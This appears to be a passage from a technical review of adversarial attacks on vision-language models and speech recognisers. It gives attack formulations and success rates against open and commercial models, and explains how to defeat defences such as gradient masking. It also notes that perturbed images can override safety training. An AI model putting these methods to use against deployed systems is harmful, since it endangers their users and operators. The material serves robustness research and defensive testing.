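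The table gives results at 8/255 for LLaVA with its standard encoder and with three adversarially trained ones. The caption scores are CIDEr scores on the COCO dataset. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches those written by people, and it can exceed 100. The answer scores are percentages of correct answers on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs.

| Encoder | Captions: clean | Single | Ensemble | Answers: clean | Single | Ensemble |
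|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 121.3 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 75.5% | 26.3% | 0% |
| FARE | 108.7 | 48.6 | 17.9 | 67.1% | 35.7% | 19.1% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet | 77.3 | 29.3 | 11.3 | 57.9% | 25.7% | 13.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 81.0 | 53.1 | 72.4% | 45.3% | 37.6% |

With standard CLIP, the model loses nearly all its ability to describe pictures under attack. The single attack left 26.3% of answers correct and the ensemble attack left none, so a tester who used only the single attack would have overestimated the model's robustness.

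The encoder makes a large difference. FARE is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on perturbed images while keeping its output close to the original's, so that it can replace CLIP in an existing model. AdvXLCLIP-L was trained on web-scale data of perturbed images and their captions, and Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA with it as the encoder. With this encoder, LLaVA performs almost as well on clean images as it does with CLIP, and it keeps about half of its answer score under the ensemble attack. They conclude that large-scale adversarial training on images with text matters most. Their comparison with the ImageNet encoder is not a controlled test of this conclusion, because that encoder is also smaller and was trained on far fewer images.

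The team also tried training LLaVA itself on perturbed images. With standard CLIP, the average clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the model still failed completely under the ensemble attack. With AdvXLCLIP-L, the training raised the average share of correct answers under the ensemble attack from 25.9% to 30.2% but lowered performance on clean images by about 2.5 points.

Targeted attacks on LLaVA with standard CLIP forced the chosen caption nearly every time at both 4/255 and 8/255. FARE resisted some of these attacks at 4/255 but mostly failed at 8/255, while models built on AdvXLCLIP-L resisted them much better. This test used 10,000 steps per attack but only 25 images, with three target captions each. Malik and colleagues also found that perturbed images can override a model's safety training and lead it to produce harmful text.

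Adding random noise to each image before LLaVA reads it raised the standard model's scores under attack to about the level of the robust models. The improvement held when the attacker averaged gradients over several noisy copies, but Malik and colleagues say it does not extend to a fully white-box attacker who adapts to the defence. Warning the model in the prompt that the image might be altered hardly helped.

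A weaker attack gives a very different picture. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran PGD on two models with 500 questions from VQAv2, using between 5 and 30 steps depending on the budget:

| Model | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 87.4% | 80.4% | 79.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 42.8% | 36.2% | 33.0% | 36.2% |

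This LLaVA has a larger language model than the one Malik and colleagues tested, and Fox and colleagues marked answers more leniently, accepting any reply that contained a reference answer. Neither difference is likely to explain a gap between 79% and zero at the same budget, since both models use CLIP to encode images. Accuracy in the Llama row also rises when the budget doubles from 8/255 to 16/255, which shows that the attack was weak.

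Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.2 Vision loses less accuracy than LLaVA, particularly at larger budgets, but their experiment does not show which model is more robust. At 16/255, Llama lost 6.6 points and LLaVA lost 10.6. However, Llama's clean accuracy was lower than LLaVA's, and it lost a larger share of it, 15% compared with 12%. Llama's clean score was also far below the 75.2% that its developer, Meta, reports for the full dataset, probably because of how the team prompted the model or prepared the images.

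### Why attacks transfer

The surrogate is the model on which an attacker computes a transfer attack. Transfer attacks work because different networks share some weaknesses. Part of the explanation, given by Goodfellow and colleagues, is that a perturbation needs only to agree in sign with enough of the second model's gradient. Another part, which Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues include in their review of theories, is that ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, including faint ones that a small perturbation can reverse. Networks trained on similar images are likely to learn many of the same faint patterns, so a perturbation that reverses them to fool one network affects the others too.

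Against a vision-language model with hidden weights, attackers usually work with several public image encoders at once. They choose a picture of something else as the target and look for the perturbation that makes the encoders' outputs for the two pictures as similar as possible:

maximise the average of sim(Eᵢ(x + δ), Eᵢ(target)) over the encoders Eᵢ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Averaging favours changes that all the encoders interpret in the same way over changes that exploit a quirk of one. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, provide a fairly direct test. With the same attack method and number of steps, going from three encoders to a stronger set of five raised the average success rate on six open models from 61.6% to 72.6%. (The attack did not use the gradients of these models, although their weights are public.)

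An attack can also fit its surrogates too closely. Shahgir and colleagues trained networks to produce perturbations directly, and the version with four times as many parameters did better on the surrogates but worse on other models.

In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier attack that used a different random crop of the image at each step. They found that the gradients from successive crops were almost at right angles, even where the crops overlapped. Many current encoders cut the image into a fixed grid of patches, so shifting the picture by even a pixel changes the contents of every patch. Averaging the gradients from several crops keeps the part of the direction they share, which is the part most likely to work on another model.

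### Success rates on models with hidden weights

Shahgir and colleagues tested three commercial models in late 2026 with a targeted attack under a norm bound of 16/255. The attack started from a perturbation proposed by a small trained network and ran for 300 steps using five public encoders. It counted as a success if a language model rated the descriptions of the attacked and target images as similar enough.

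| Model | ImageNet pairs | ObjectNet pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36.8% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50.7% | 36.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.1% | 49.6% |
| Six open models, average | 76.2% | 59.6% |

Zhao and colleagues reported higher success rates at the same budget and number of steps: 60% on GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. With two more surrogates, these rose to 73%, 75% and 99%. The rate was also high, at 98%, on GPT-o3, an older model that reasons about images before answering. It sometimes mentioned odd patterns in the picture but still described the target.

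The two papers' figures for GPT-6.1 Sol, 61% to 75% in one and 36.8% in the other, show how much the results depend on the test. Zhao and colleagues' main results come from 100 pairs of images, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points. The papers also used different images, attacks and judges. Changing the judge alone can change the measured success rate considerably. When Shahgir and colleagues gave the same descriptions of attacked images to a second judge, the average success rate on the open models rose from 72.6% to 82.4%. Companies also update their models, so a later test of the same product may give a different result.

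Transfer attacks need much larger perturbations than white-box attacks. When Shahgir and colleagues halved the budget to 8/255, the success rate of a three-encoder attack on the open models fell from 69.0% of pairs to 25.4%. At 4/255, Zhao and colleagues found that every transfer attack they tried was weak against GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. White-box attacks on LLaVA forced an exact caption nearly every time at that budget. LLaVA is older and smaller, and its attackers ran far more steps, so access to the weights may not account for the whole difference. A budget of 16/255 also makes the attack easier to notice, since people in Redgrave and Czajka's bird study spotted most changes of half that size.

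## Measuring the attacks on speech recognisers

A speech recogniser turns a recording into text. An attacker who knows its weights can compute how each part of the recording affects the loss, just as with an image. The input is a waveform, a list of sound-pressure measurements called samples. Recognisers commonly use 16,000 samples per second, so a five-second command contains 80,000 numbers, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. The output is a sequence of characters or words, so an attack can corrupt only part of it.

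### Two losses for a sequence

Older recognisers such as DeepSpeech and newer ones such as wav2vec 2.0 use connectionist temporal classification (CTC). The network cuts the recording into short frames, 50 per second in DeepSpeech, and gives each frame a probability for every character and for a blank. To produce the text, the recogniser merges repeated characters and then deletes the blanks. For example, "h h e l l _ l o" becomes "hello", where the underscore is a blank.

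Many frame sequences produce the same text, and CTC adds up their probabilities. Suppose a recording has two frames and the correct text is "a". The network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 in the first frame and 0.5 in the second, and gives the rest to the blank. The sequences "a a", "a _" and "_ a" all produce "a", with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The total is 0.8, so the CTC loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22.

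Whisper, OpenAI's family of open recognisers, generates a transcript one token at a time. Its loss is the next-token cross-entropy already described for vision-language models.

### Error rates and decibels

The word error rate compares the transcript with a reference text:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the reference. If someone says "turn off the kitchen light" and the recogniser writes "turn of the chicken light now", there are two substitutions and one insertion against five reference words, so the word error rate is 60%. Insertions can push the rate above 100%. Testers usually count a targeted attack as successful only if the transcript matches the chosen sentence exactly.

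There are two common measures of the size of a perturbation, both in decibels (dB). Relative loudness compares the peaks of the perturbation and the recording:

relative loudness = 20 log₁₀ (max |δ| / max |x|)

A perturbation at −20 dB has a peak one tenth as high as the peak of the speech. At −31 dB, its peak is about 2.8% as high. Because relative loudness compares peaks, a limit on it is an L∞ budget for a given recording.

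The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares Euclidean lengths instead, so for a given recording it corresponds to an L2 budget:

SNR = 20 log₁₀ (‖x‖ / ‖δ‖)

A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. At 40 dB, the perturbation's L2 norm is 1% of the recording's, and at 27 dB it is about 4.5%.

Relative loudness and SNR are not interchangeable, because speech has peaks far above its average level. If a recording has a peak of 1 and a root-mean-square level of 0.1, changing every sample by 0.01 gives a relative loudness of −40 dB but an SNR of only 20 dB. Misreading the −40 dB as an SNR of 40 dB would make the perturbation seem ten times smaller than it is.

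### The attack on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, showed that a small perturbation can make a recogniser transcribe any recording as any chosen phrase. Their attack on Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech adapts their earlier image attack:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · CTC loss of the target phrase, subject to relative loudness ≤ τ

The attack computes gradients through the whole system, including the step that converts the waveform into frequencies. Like the L∞ image attack, it keeps lowering the limit τ until it can no longer find a quieter perturbation that works.

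The test used the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, a public collection of recorded sentences, with ten randomly chosen wrong phrases as targets for each clip. The attack succeeded on every pair, with an average relative loudness of −31 dB. The 95% interval ran from −45 to −15 dB, or from 0.6% to 18% of the speech peak, so some perturbations were far from quiet. Each extra character in the target phrase added about 0.1 dB to the loudness. One attack took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes per attack when the card ran ten at once.

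The CTC loss needlessly keeps strengthening characters that are already right. A margin loss that ignores those characters lowered the average perturbation to −38 dB, or 1.3% of the recording's peak. These quieter perturbations reliably produced the target transcript only with a greedy decoder, which takes the most likely character in each frame. With a beam-search decoder, which compares several candidate transcripts, the output was often close to the target but not identical.

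Some attacks needed louder perturbations than others. Carlini and Wagner could make DeepSpeech transcribe any phrase as silence with a perturbation below −45 dB. Making it transcribe classical music as a chosen phrase took −20 dB on average, and making it output 50 characters per second, its maximum, took −18 dB.

The fast gradient sign method could cause spelling mistakes but could not produce a chosen phrase. As the audio was moved further in the direction the method gave, the loss fell quickly at first, then levelled off well before the transcript matched the phrase. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the linear explanation of adversarial examples does not hold for audio. The result shows that a single step is too crude for a targeted attack on this recogniser. Such an attack is harder than the untargeted attacks on images that the linear explanation was meant to account for.

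### Hiding the perturbation under louder sounds

Listeners could often hear the perturbations that the 2018 paper called nearly inaudible. A loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies, an effect called masking. MP3 encoders use a model of hearing based on this effect to discard sounds that listeners would not notice. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (also 2018) used the same model to place the perturbation where the recording masks it.

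Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, applied masking to Lingvo, a neural recogniser from Google. For each window of about an eighth of a second, they computed a threshold at every frequency below which a listener should hear nothing new. Their attack has two stages:

1. Find a perturbation that produces the target sentence under a shrinking L∞ limit, as in the DeepSpeech attack.
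2. Drop the L∞ limit and penalise the perturbation only where it rises above the masking threshold, while keeping the target sentence.

The attack made Lingvo produce the exact target sentence for all 1,000 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. On the same clips without the attack, Lingvo got only 58.6% of sentences entirely right, with a word error rate of 4.47%.

The team then asked listeners with headphones to judge 100 of the clips alongside versions made with the 2018 attack:

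| Listeners' judgement | Unaltered clip | 2018 attack | Masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard background noise in a single clip | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Thought the clip identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% |
| Picked the original as more natural than the attacked clip | – | 82% | 66% |

Guessing would give 50% in the last row, so the masked perturbations were hard to hear but not inaudible.

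The second stage does not limit the largest change to a sample, yet its results sound cleaner than those of an attack that minimises that change. An L∞ bound treats a change in a silent pause the same as a change under a loud vowel, although listeners hear the one in the pause more easily. Norm bounds are still useful for comparing speech attacks and models at the same perturbation size. A tester needs a masking model or, better, human listeners to support a claim that nobody would notice a perturbation.

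### Error rates for Whisper and wav2vec 2.0

OpenAI trained Whisper on about 680,000 hours of speech, and it copes well with background noise. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) tested whether it also withstands attacks. They ran 200 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) under an L2 budget on 75 LibriSpeech clips. The table gives word error rates for the multilingual Whisper models and for a SpeechBrain model trained only on LibriSpeech. The white noise is as loud as the speech.

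| Model | Parameters | Clean | White noise, 0 dB | PGD, 40 dB | PGD, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 39 million | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% |
| Whisper base | 74 million | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Whisper medium | 769 million | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% |
| Whisper large | 1,550 million | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |
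| SpeechBrain | 165 million | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |

Adversarial perturbations did slightly more damage to every Whisper model in the table than white noise with a hundred times the amplitude. Whisper small handled the noise much better than the SpeechBrain model but did about as badly under attack. This agrees with the evidence from image models that more training data does little to protect against gradient-based attacks. Larger Whisper models did better, though they still got at least a third of the words wrong.

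Olivier and Raj also tried to make Whisper transcribe clips as "OK Google, browse to evil.com". They gave extra weight to the first token, which was the hardest to change, and the attack succeeded on 53% to 100% of the 17 clips, depending on the model. With so few clips, the margin of error can reach 24 points. They report counting only attacks with an SNR above 30 dB as successes, yet the average SNRs they give for the two largest multilingual models are 29.5 and 26.6 dB, so the success rates reported for those two models may be too high.

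Multilingual Whisper models first identify the language, and this step is easier to attack. Thirty steps of PGD at 45 dB made Whisper medium misidentify the language. The word error rate then rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian speech. A single perturbation, computed on 70 clips and added to new recordings at about 40 dB, raised error rates by 20 to 40 points.

More recent measurements separate the effect of the attack from that of the added noise. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, scaled 1,000 LibriSpeech clips to a peak of 1 and compared 100 steps of PGD with random noise under the same L∞ budget:

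| Budget | Relative loudness | Whisper base: noise | Whisper base: PGD | wav2vec 2.0: noise | wav2vec 2.0: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −80 dB | 5.3% | 6.8% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| 0.001 | −60 dB | 5.2% | 38.5% | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| 0.005 | −46 dB | 5.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% | 17.4% |
| 0.02 | −34 dB | 6.1% | 95.5% | 5.2% | 34.1% |

The error rates on clean audio were 5.3% for Whisper and 3.9% for wav2vec 2.0. Automatic scores of sound quality were similar for the noise and the attack at each budget, so the extra errors come from the direction of the perturbation. Other results cast doubt on wav2vec 2.0's large apparent advantage in robustness over Whisper. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) attacked a larger, multilingual wav2vec 2.0 model with a PGD variant that uses momentum and an adaptive step size, and the model's error rate exceeded 100% in Polish, Portuguese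 and Arabic. The two studies used different models, recordings and attacks, and Prescott and colleagues used a fixed step with no restarts.

Testers cannot run AutoAttack unchanged on a speech recogniser. Nafez and colleagues dropped two of its four attacks, targeted DLR and FAB, because these need a fixed set of classes. They kept an adaptive form of PGD and a version of Square Attack that works on frequencies over time. Against their own defended models, this reduced AutoAttack was usually weaker than their PGD variant. Speech papers therefore tend to use their own attacks, which makes their results harder to compare than those for images.

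### From a public model to a private one

Many organisations take a public recogniser, train it further on their own recordings and keep the new weights secret. Nafez and colleagues tested whether this secrecy protects the fine-tuned models from attack. They computed perturbations on the public model at an SNR of 27 dB, without querying the fine-tuned models, and then played the altered files to them. Across four models and three languages, the average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%.

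The newest Whisper model in the test, Large V3 Turbo, did somewhat better than average in two of the languages:

| Language | Fine-tuned, clean | Fine-tuned, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | 9.6% | 68.4% |
| Portuguese | 12.6% | 75.8% |
| Arabic | 24.9% | 106.1% |

Increasing the Polish fine-tuning data from 30 to 1,000 hours lowered the error rate under attack by only 4 to 5 points, leaving it at around 82%.

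The kind of error depended on the model's design. Whisper predicts each token from the ones before it, so after an error it can repeat itself or produce fluent text unrelated to the recording. In one example, it replaced a Portuguese sentence about a late train with a subtitle credit and a thank-you for watching. Someone reading that transcript would have no way to tell it was wrong. CTC models produce misspelled fragments instead, which are easier to notice.

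Attacks transfer much less well between models that do not share their starting weights. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that most waveform attacks computed on Whisper small had little effect on CTC models built on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. A company that fine-tunes a public model is therefore at greater risk than one that trains its own, if the attacker can guess which public model it used.

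### Silencing a recogniser and rewriting speech

Some attacks add a short sound before the speech and leave the speech unchanged. Whisper stops transcribing when it predicts an end marker, so an attacker can look for a sound that makes the marker the most likely first token. One such sound works on many recordings. Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, tested a 0.64-second sound on recordings of talks, using two small English models, tiny.en and small.en. Earlier work had recommended an amplitude limit of 0.02, but they found that 0.005 still worked. In their main comparison, the sound produced an empty transcript for 93% of recordings with tiny.en and 94% with small.en.

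To test transfer, Wong and Shen trained the sound on one model and played it to the other. None of the transcripts was empty. They also tried a looser goal, which allowed the end marker to appear anywhere in the first few tokens. In the transfer experiment, this raised the share of empty transcripts from 80% to 98% on tiny.en but lowered it from 95% to 23% on small.en, where the training had not converged.

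Speech enhancement systems, which remove noise from calls and hearing aids, output sound instead of text. Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, tried to make such a system output a different sentence from the one spoken. They ran 150 steps of PGD under an L2 budget, and scaled down each step at frequencies where a listener would hear the change. Five Whisper models then transcribed the output. In this table, a low word error rate means that the attack succeeded, because the reference is the attacker's sentence:

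| Enhancement model | WER against the attacker's sentence | SNR of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts clean speech directly | 20% | 12.9 dB |
| Predicts a mask to apply to the input | 23% | 12.9 dB |
| Diffusion model | 80% | 7.9 dB |

These perturbations are much larger than those that fool recognisers. At 12.9 dB, the perturbation's amplitude is over a fifth of the input's, although the input already contained background noise. When Makarov and colleagues lowered the limit on the perturbation's size for the direct model, the error rate rose to 45% at 21 dB and 117% at 32 dB, so the quiet attacks failed.

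They attribute the diffusion model's resistance to the random noise it adds as it builds its output. But randomness also makes gradients noisy, and 150 steps may be too few to overcome that noise. The result shows that the diffusion model is harder to attack, but a longer attack might still succeed.

### Playback through air and compression

Most of these attacks alter a digital file, so they threaten services that accept uploads, such as captioning or moderation, more than they threaten smart speakers. The adversarial audio from the 2018 DeepSpeech attack stopped working when Carlini and Wagner played it through a loudspeaker and recorded it again. Adding a little random noise also stopped the recogniser from transcribing the target phrase.

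An attacker can prepare for such distortion by including it in the optimisation. The perturbation had to be about 10 dB louder to survive added noise at −30 dB, and about 15 dB louder to survive MP3 compression. At the average of −31 dB, the perturbation's peak is 2.8% of the speech peak, and making it 15 dB louder would raise that to about 16%.

Qin and colleagues did the same for echoes. At each step, they passed the altered recording through a randomly chosen simulated room, so that the perturbation would work in many rooms. They then tested 100 clips in 100 new simulated rooms:

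| Attack | Exact target sentence | Listeners who heard noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 attack | 0% | not tested again |
| Masked attack | 0% | not tested again |
| Trained on rooms | 63% | 100% |
| Trained on rooms, then masked | 50% | 83% |

Only 6% of listeners in this experiment heard noise in the unaltered clips. Making the perturbation work in simulated rooms therefore made it clearly audible, and even these versions did not fully work when played over the air. Qin and colleagues mention other attacks from the period that worked over the air, but these used short phrases or much louder perturbations.

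Compression weakens an attack that was not designed to withstand it, but it can also damage the speech. At a budget of 0.001, Prescott and colleagues found that heavy MP3 compression cut Whisper's error rate from 38.5% to 19.6% but raised wav2vec 2.0's from 10.1% to 17.5%. Opus, a codec common in internet calls, gave similar results. Wong and Shen found that mu-law compression, an old telephone method, left the silencing sound as effective as before.

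### Filters and random noise as defences

Neural codecs compress speech with much less damage. They turn a recording into a list of entries from learned codebooks and rebuild the sound from those entries. In the same test, the codec Mimi reduced the error rate under attack to 8.9% for Whisper and 5.2% for wav2vec 2.0, close to the rates on clean speech. Codecs seemed to work best with a moderate number of codebooks, because too few damaged the speech and too many preserved the perturbation.

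PGD computed these perturbations on the recogniser alone, without the codec. Including the codec is difficult because choosing the nearest codebook entry gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Prescott and colleagues tried two solutions. One treats the codec as if it passed the gradient through unchanged. The other, SoftVQ-PGD, replaces the nearest entry with a weighted average of all entries during the attack, gradually shifts the weight to the nearest one, and tests the result on the real codec. The simpler method made the defence look better than it was. SoftVQ-PGD largely removed the advantage of using a moderate number of codebooks, so the apparent optimum came from the choice of attack. The team did not tune SoftVQ-PGD for each codec, and a stronger attack may exist.

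A low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, weakened Wong and Shen's silencing sound most when its cut-off was between 6.5 and 7 kHz. They had trained the sound without the filter. An attacker who knew of the filter could include it in the training, because gradients pass easily through it, so the result is little evidence of how well the filter would work against such an attacker.

Olivier and Raj added random noise to each recording before Whisper base transcribed it. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 reduced the error rate under PGD at 35 dB from 90.3% to 35.6%, but raised the error rate on unattacked recordings from 3.4% to 9.6%. Increasing the noise further raised both error rates.

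*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) runs the speech recogniser in one of three number formats, chosen at random for each recording, because a perturbation computed in one format often fails in another. The defence needs no retraining and usually doesn't raise the error rate on clean speech. Whisper's error rate stayed at about 2.0%, though one older type of model's rose from 2.9% to 3.8%.

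To test an attacker who knows the defence, Pizarro and colleagues optimised the perturbation for all three formats at once. They report that this attacker had to add clearly audible noise when the defence combined varying precision with a detector of uncertain predictions. But these attacks aimed to produce a chosen sentence, and a defence can spoil that sentence much more easily than it can restore the correct one. The untargeted results in the next table are far less favourable to the defence.

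### Adversarial training and fine-tuning against transfer

Liao and colleagues compared several defences of Whisper small on LibriSpeech. They computed every attack on the undefended model and then played the files to the defended versions, so none of these attacks adapted to the defence. The figures are word error rates:

| Defence | Clean | PGD | VMI-FGSM | Silencing sound | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
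| None | 4.8% | 61.1% | 78.8% | 99.5% | 75.4% |
| Adversarial training | 5.7% | 8.7% | 30.3% | 6.1% | 71.3% |
| Low-pass filter | 6.5% | 16.3% | 42.0% | 7.5% | 68.4% |
| AudioPure, a generative filter | 6.2% | 8.4% | 42.4% | 6.8% | 70.9% |
| Vote across number formats | 4.8% | 45.6% | 78.3% | 79.5% | 78.6% |

VMI-FGSM, which steadies its steps with gradients from nearby points, more than tripled the error rate. A tester who used only PGD would have missed this and concluded that adversarial training had nearly solved the problem. The vote across number formats barely affected VMI-FGSM, even though the attack was not adapted to the defence.

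Liao and colleagues' own feature attack takes the output of a network that represents speech sounds, changes it by up to 10% of its length, and uses a second network to turn the result back into audio. It defeated every defence in the table, but its perturbation has no norm bound on the waveform. The result therefore shows that these defences do not extend to other kinds of change, but leaves open whether they fail within the norm bound they were built for.

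Nafez and colleagues designed a defence, TransferBreaker, for the narrower problem of attacks computed on a public model and used against a private one. Ordinary adversarial training recomputes the perturbations on the model being trained. TransferBreaker instead uses two kinds of perturbation, each half the time. One comes from the frozen public model, and the other starts with the public model's gradient and gradually mixes in the private model's. An extra penalty keeps the private model's internal representation of an attacked recording close to the public model's representation of the clean recording.

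| Training | Clean | Attack from the public model | Attack from a copy | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4% | 92.6% | – | – |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 20.3% | 42.8% | 45.0% | 57.6% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% | 43.1% | 57.8% |

The first two columns are averages over all models and languages, and the last two are averages over smaller sets in Polish and Portuguese. For the third column, the attacker knows the defence and uses it to train a copy on other recordings. That knowledge removed most of TransferBreaker's advantage over ordinary adversarial fine-tuning. Attacks made with a copy trained on the target's own data were stronger still, causing error rates of 45% to 53%, which is 8 to 9 points below a white-box attack.

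Training only on perturbations from the public model gave even narrower protection. For Whisper medium in Polish, it lowered the error rate under the public-model attack to 22.4%, slightly better than the full method's 24.2%, but the error rate against the copy was 57.6%, compared with 44.1% for the full method.

Filters did worse against the public-model attack. With a speech denoiser in front of the fine-tuned Polish model, the error rate was 64.2%. A diffusion model that regenerates the recording reduced it to 51.8%, but raised the error rate on clean recordings from 9.6% to 23.1%. TransferBreaker instead slows training. Each pass through the data took 5.2 hours, compared with 2.9 for adversarial fine-tuning and 0.4 for ordinary fine-tuning. TransferBreaker is a reasonable choice for a company whose attackers have only the public model. If an attacker obtains the private weights, a model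 trained with it still gets more than half the words wrong at 27 dB.

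## Checking whether a failed attack means a robust model

An attack can fail because no perturbation within the norm bound fools the model, or because one exists and the attack didn't find it. The measured accuracy is the same in both cases. A common cause of the second is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients no longer help the attack find such a perturbation. Gradient masking made defensive distillation and training on one-step attacks look effective. To tell masking from robustness, testers look for signs that the attack is malfunctioning, then build an adaptive attack, which is designed for that specific defence.

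### Three forms of masking and their remedies

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three forms of gradient masking and a remedy for each. (They call masking "obfuscated gradients" when it follows from the defence's design and the network did not learn it in training.)

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because part of the defence is not differentiable. Suppose a defence tries to erase small perturbations by rounding each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.1. A linear classifier then computes a score from the three rounded pixels a, b and c, and a positive score is correct:

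score = 2a − 3b + c + 0.4

The attacker has an L∞ budget of 0.04:

| | Pixels | After rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.46, 0.53, 0.31 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Attacked image | 0.42, 0.57, 0.27 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 | −0.3 |

The gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so PGD never moves from its starting point. An attacker can get around this by running the defence as it is but computing the gradient as if rounding returned its input unchanged. That gradient is (2, −3, 1), and a single step against its signs produces the attacked image. Rounding erases the change to the third pixel, but the other two pixels cross a threshold and change by 0.1 each. For this image the defence helps the attacker, because the same perturbation would have lowered the score by only 0.24 without rounding.

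Athalye and colleagues named this technique backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For a classifier f behind a preprocessing step g that roughly preserves the image, it uses:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

If g changes the image too much for this to work, the attacker can substitute any smooth function that resembles g, but only on the backward pass. When the team also used the substitute on the forward pass, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another. Because each step is only approximately right, the attack often needs more steps than usual.

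BPDA still works on current systems. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested it on an AI agent that compresses images of web-shop pages as JPEGs before looking at them. With visible perturbations, the agent's accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the compression and 8.3% against one who used BPDA.

A defence can mask gradients even when every part of it is differentiable. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), an ordinary convolutional network placed in front of the classifier masked the gradients.

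Random gradients arise when a defence adds noise or transforms the image at random, so that each run gives a different gradient. The attacker averages the gradient over k random transformations t₁ to t_k:

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

This is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Suppose one entry of the true average gradient is 0.1, and the randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single run gives the right sign only 58% of the time. Averaging 100 runs cuts the standard deviation to 0.05 and gives the right sign 98% of the time. In the web-shop test, an attacker who averaged just two runs per step reduced the accuracy of an agent protected by random noise from 39.6% to 12.1%.

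Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that run a network in a loop, for example to clean up an image before classifying it. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the passes together. Over 50 passes, a gradient that halves each time shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁵, and one that is multiplied by 1.5 each time becomes more than 600 million times as large. The attacker can avoid the loop by writing the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the cleaning step g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker then searches over z, which doesn't require the gradient of g. The attacker can also use BPDA, with a simple stand-in for the whole loop.

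### Warning signs

The first five results in this table come from Athalye and colleagues' list of signs that an attack is failing. The sixth is just as common but harder to interpret.

| Result | What it implies | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| One step fools more images than many steps | The longer attack is stuck | Shorter steps, random starts, another loss |
| A larger budget does not lower accuracy | The attack is not using the extra room | Larger steps for larger budgets |
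| An unlimited budget leaves some images correct | The attack is certainly failing | Inspect the logits, and remove or replace the part that blocks the gradient |
| A transfer or gradient-free attack beats the white-box one | The gradients are misleading | BPDA, or gradients from a simplified copy of the defence |
| Random search succeeds where gradients fail | The gradients are misleading, or the model's answers are unstable | Run unaltered images repeatedly, then use EOT |
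| More steps change nothing | The attack has converged, or it never moved | Check whether the loss rose, then restart with another loss |

An unlimited budget gives the clearest test, because the attacker can replace the picture entirely and a working attack should bring accuracy to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) ran this test on small networks that read ballots. At a budget of 255/255, PGD with momentum still left one network 16% accurate. On another dataset, the single-step attack FGSM brought accuracy to zero while the multi-step attacks did not, which is a second warning sign that an attack is failing. All these attacks used the cross-entropy loss.

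The same test works with a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image grey. A defence based on error-correcting codes reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy at that budget, and its developers cited the decline in accuracy as evidence that it did not mask gradients. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) drew the opposite conclusion, because the accuracy should have been zero.

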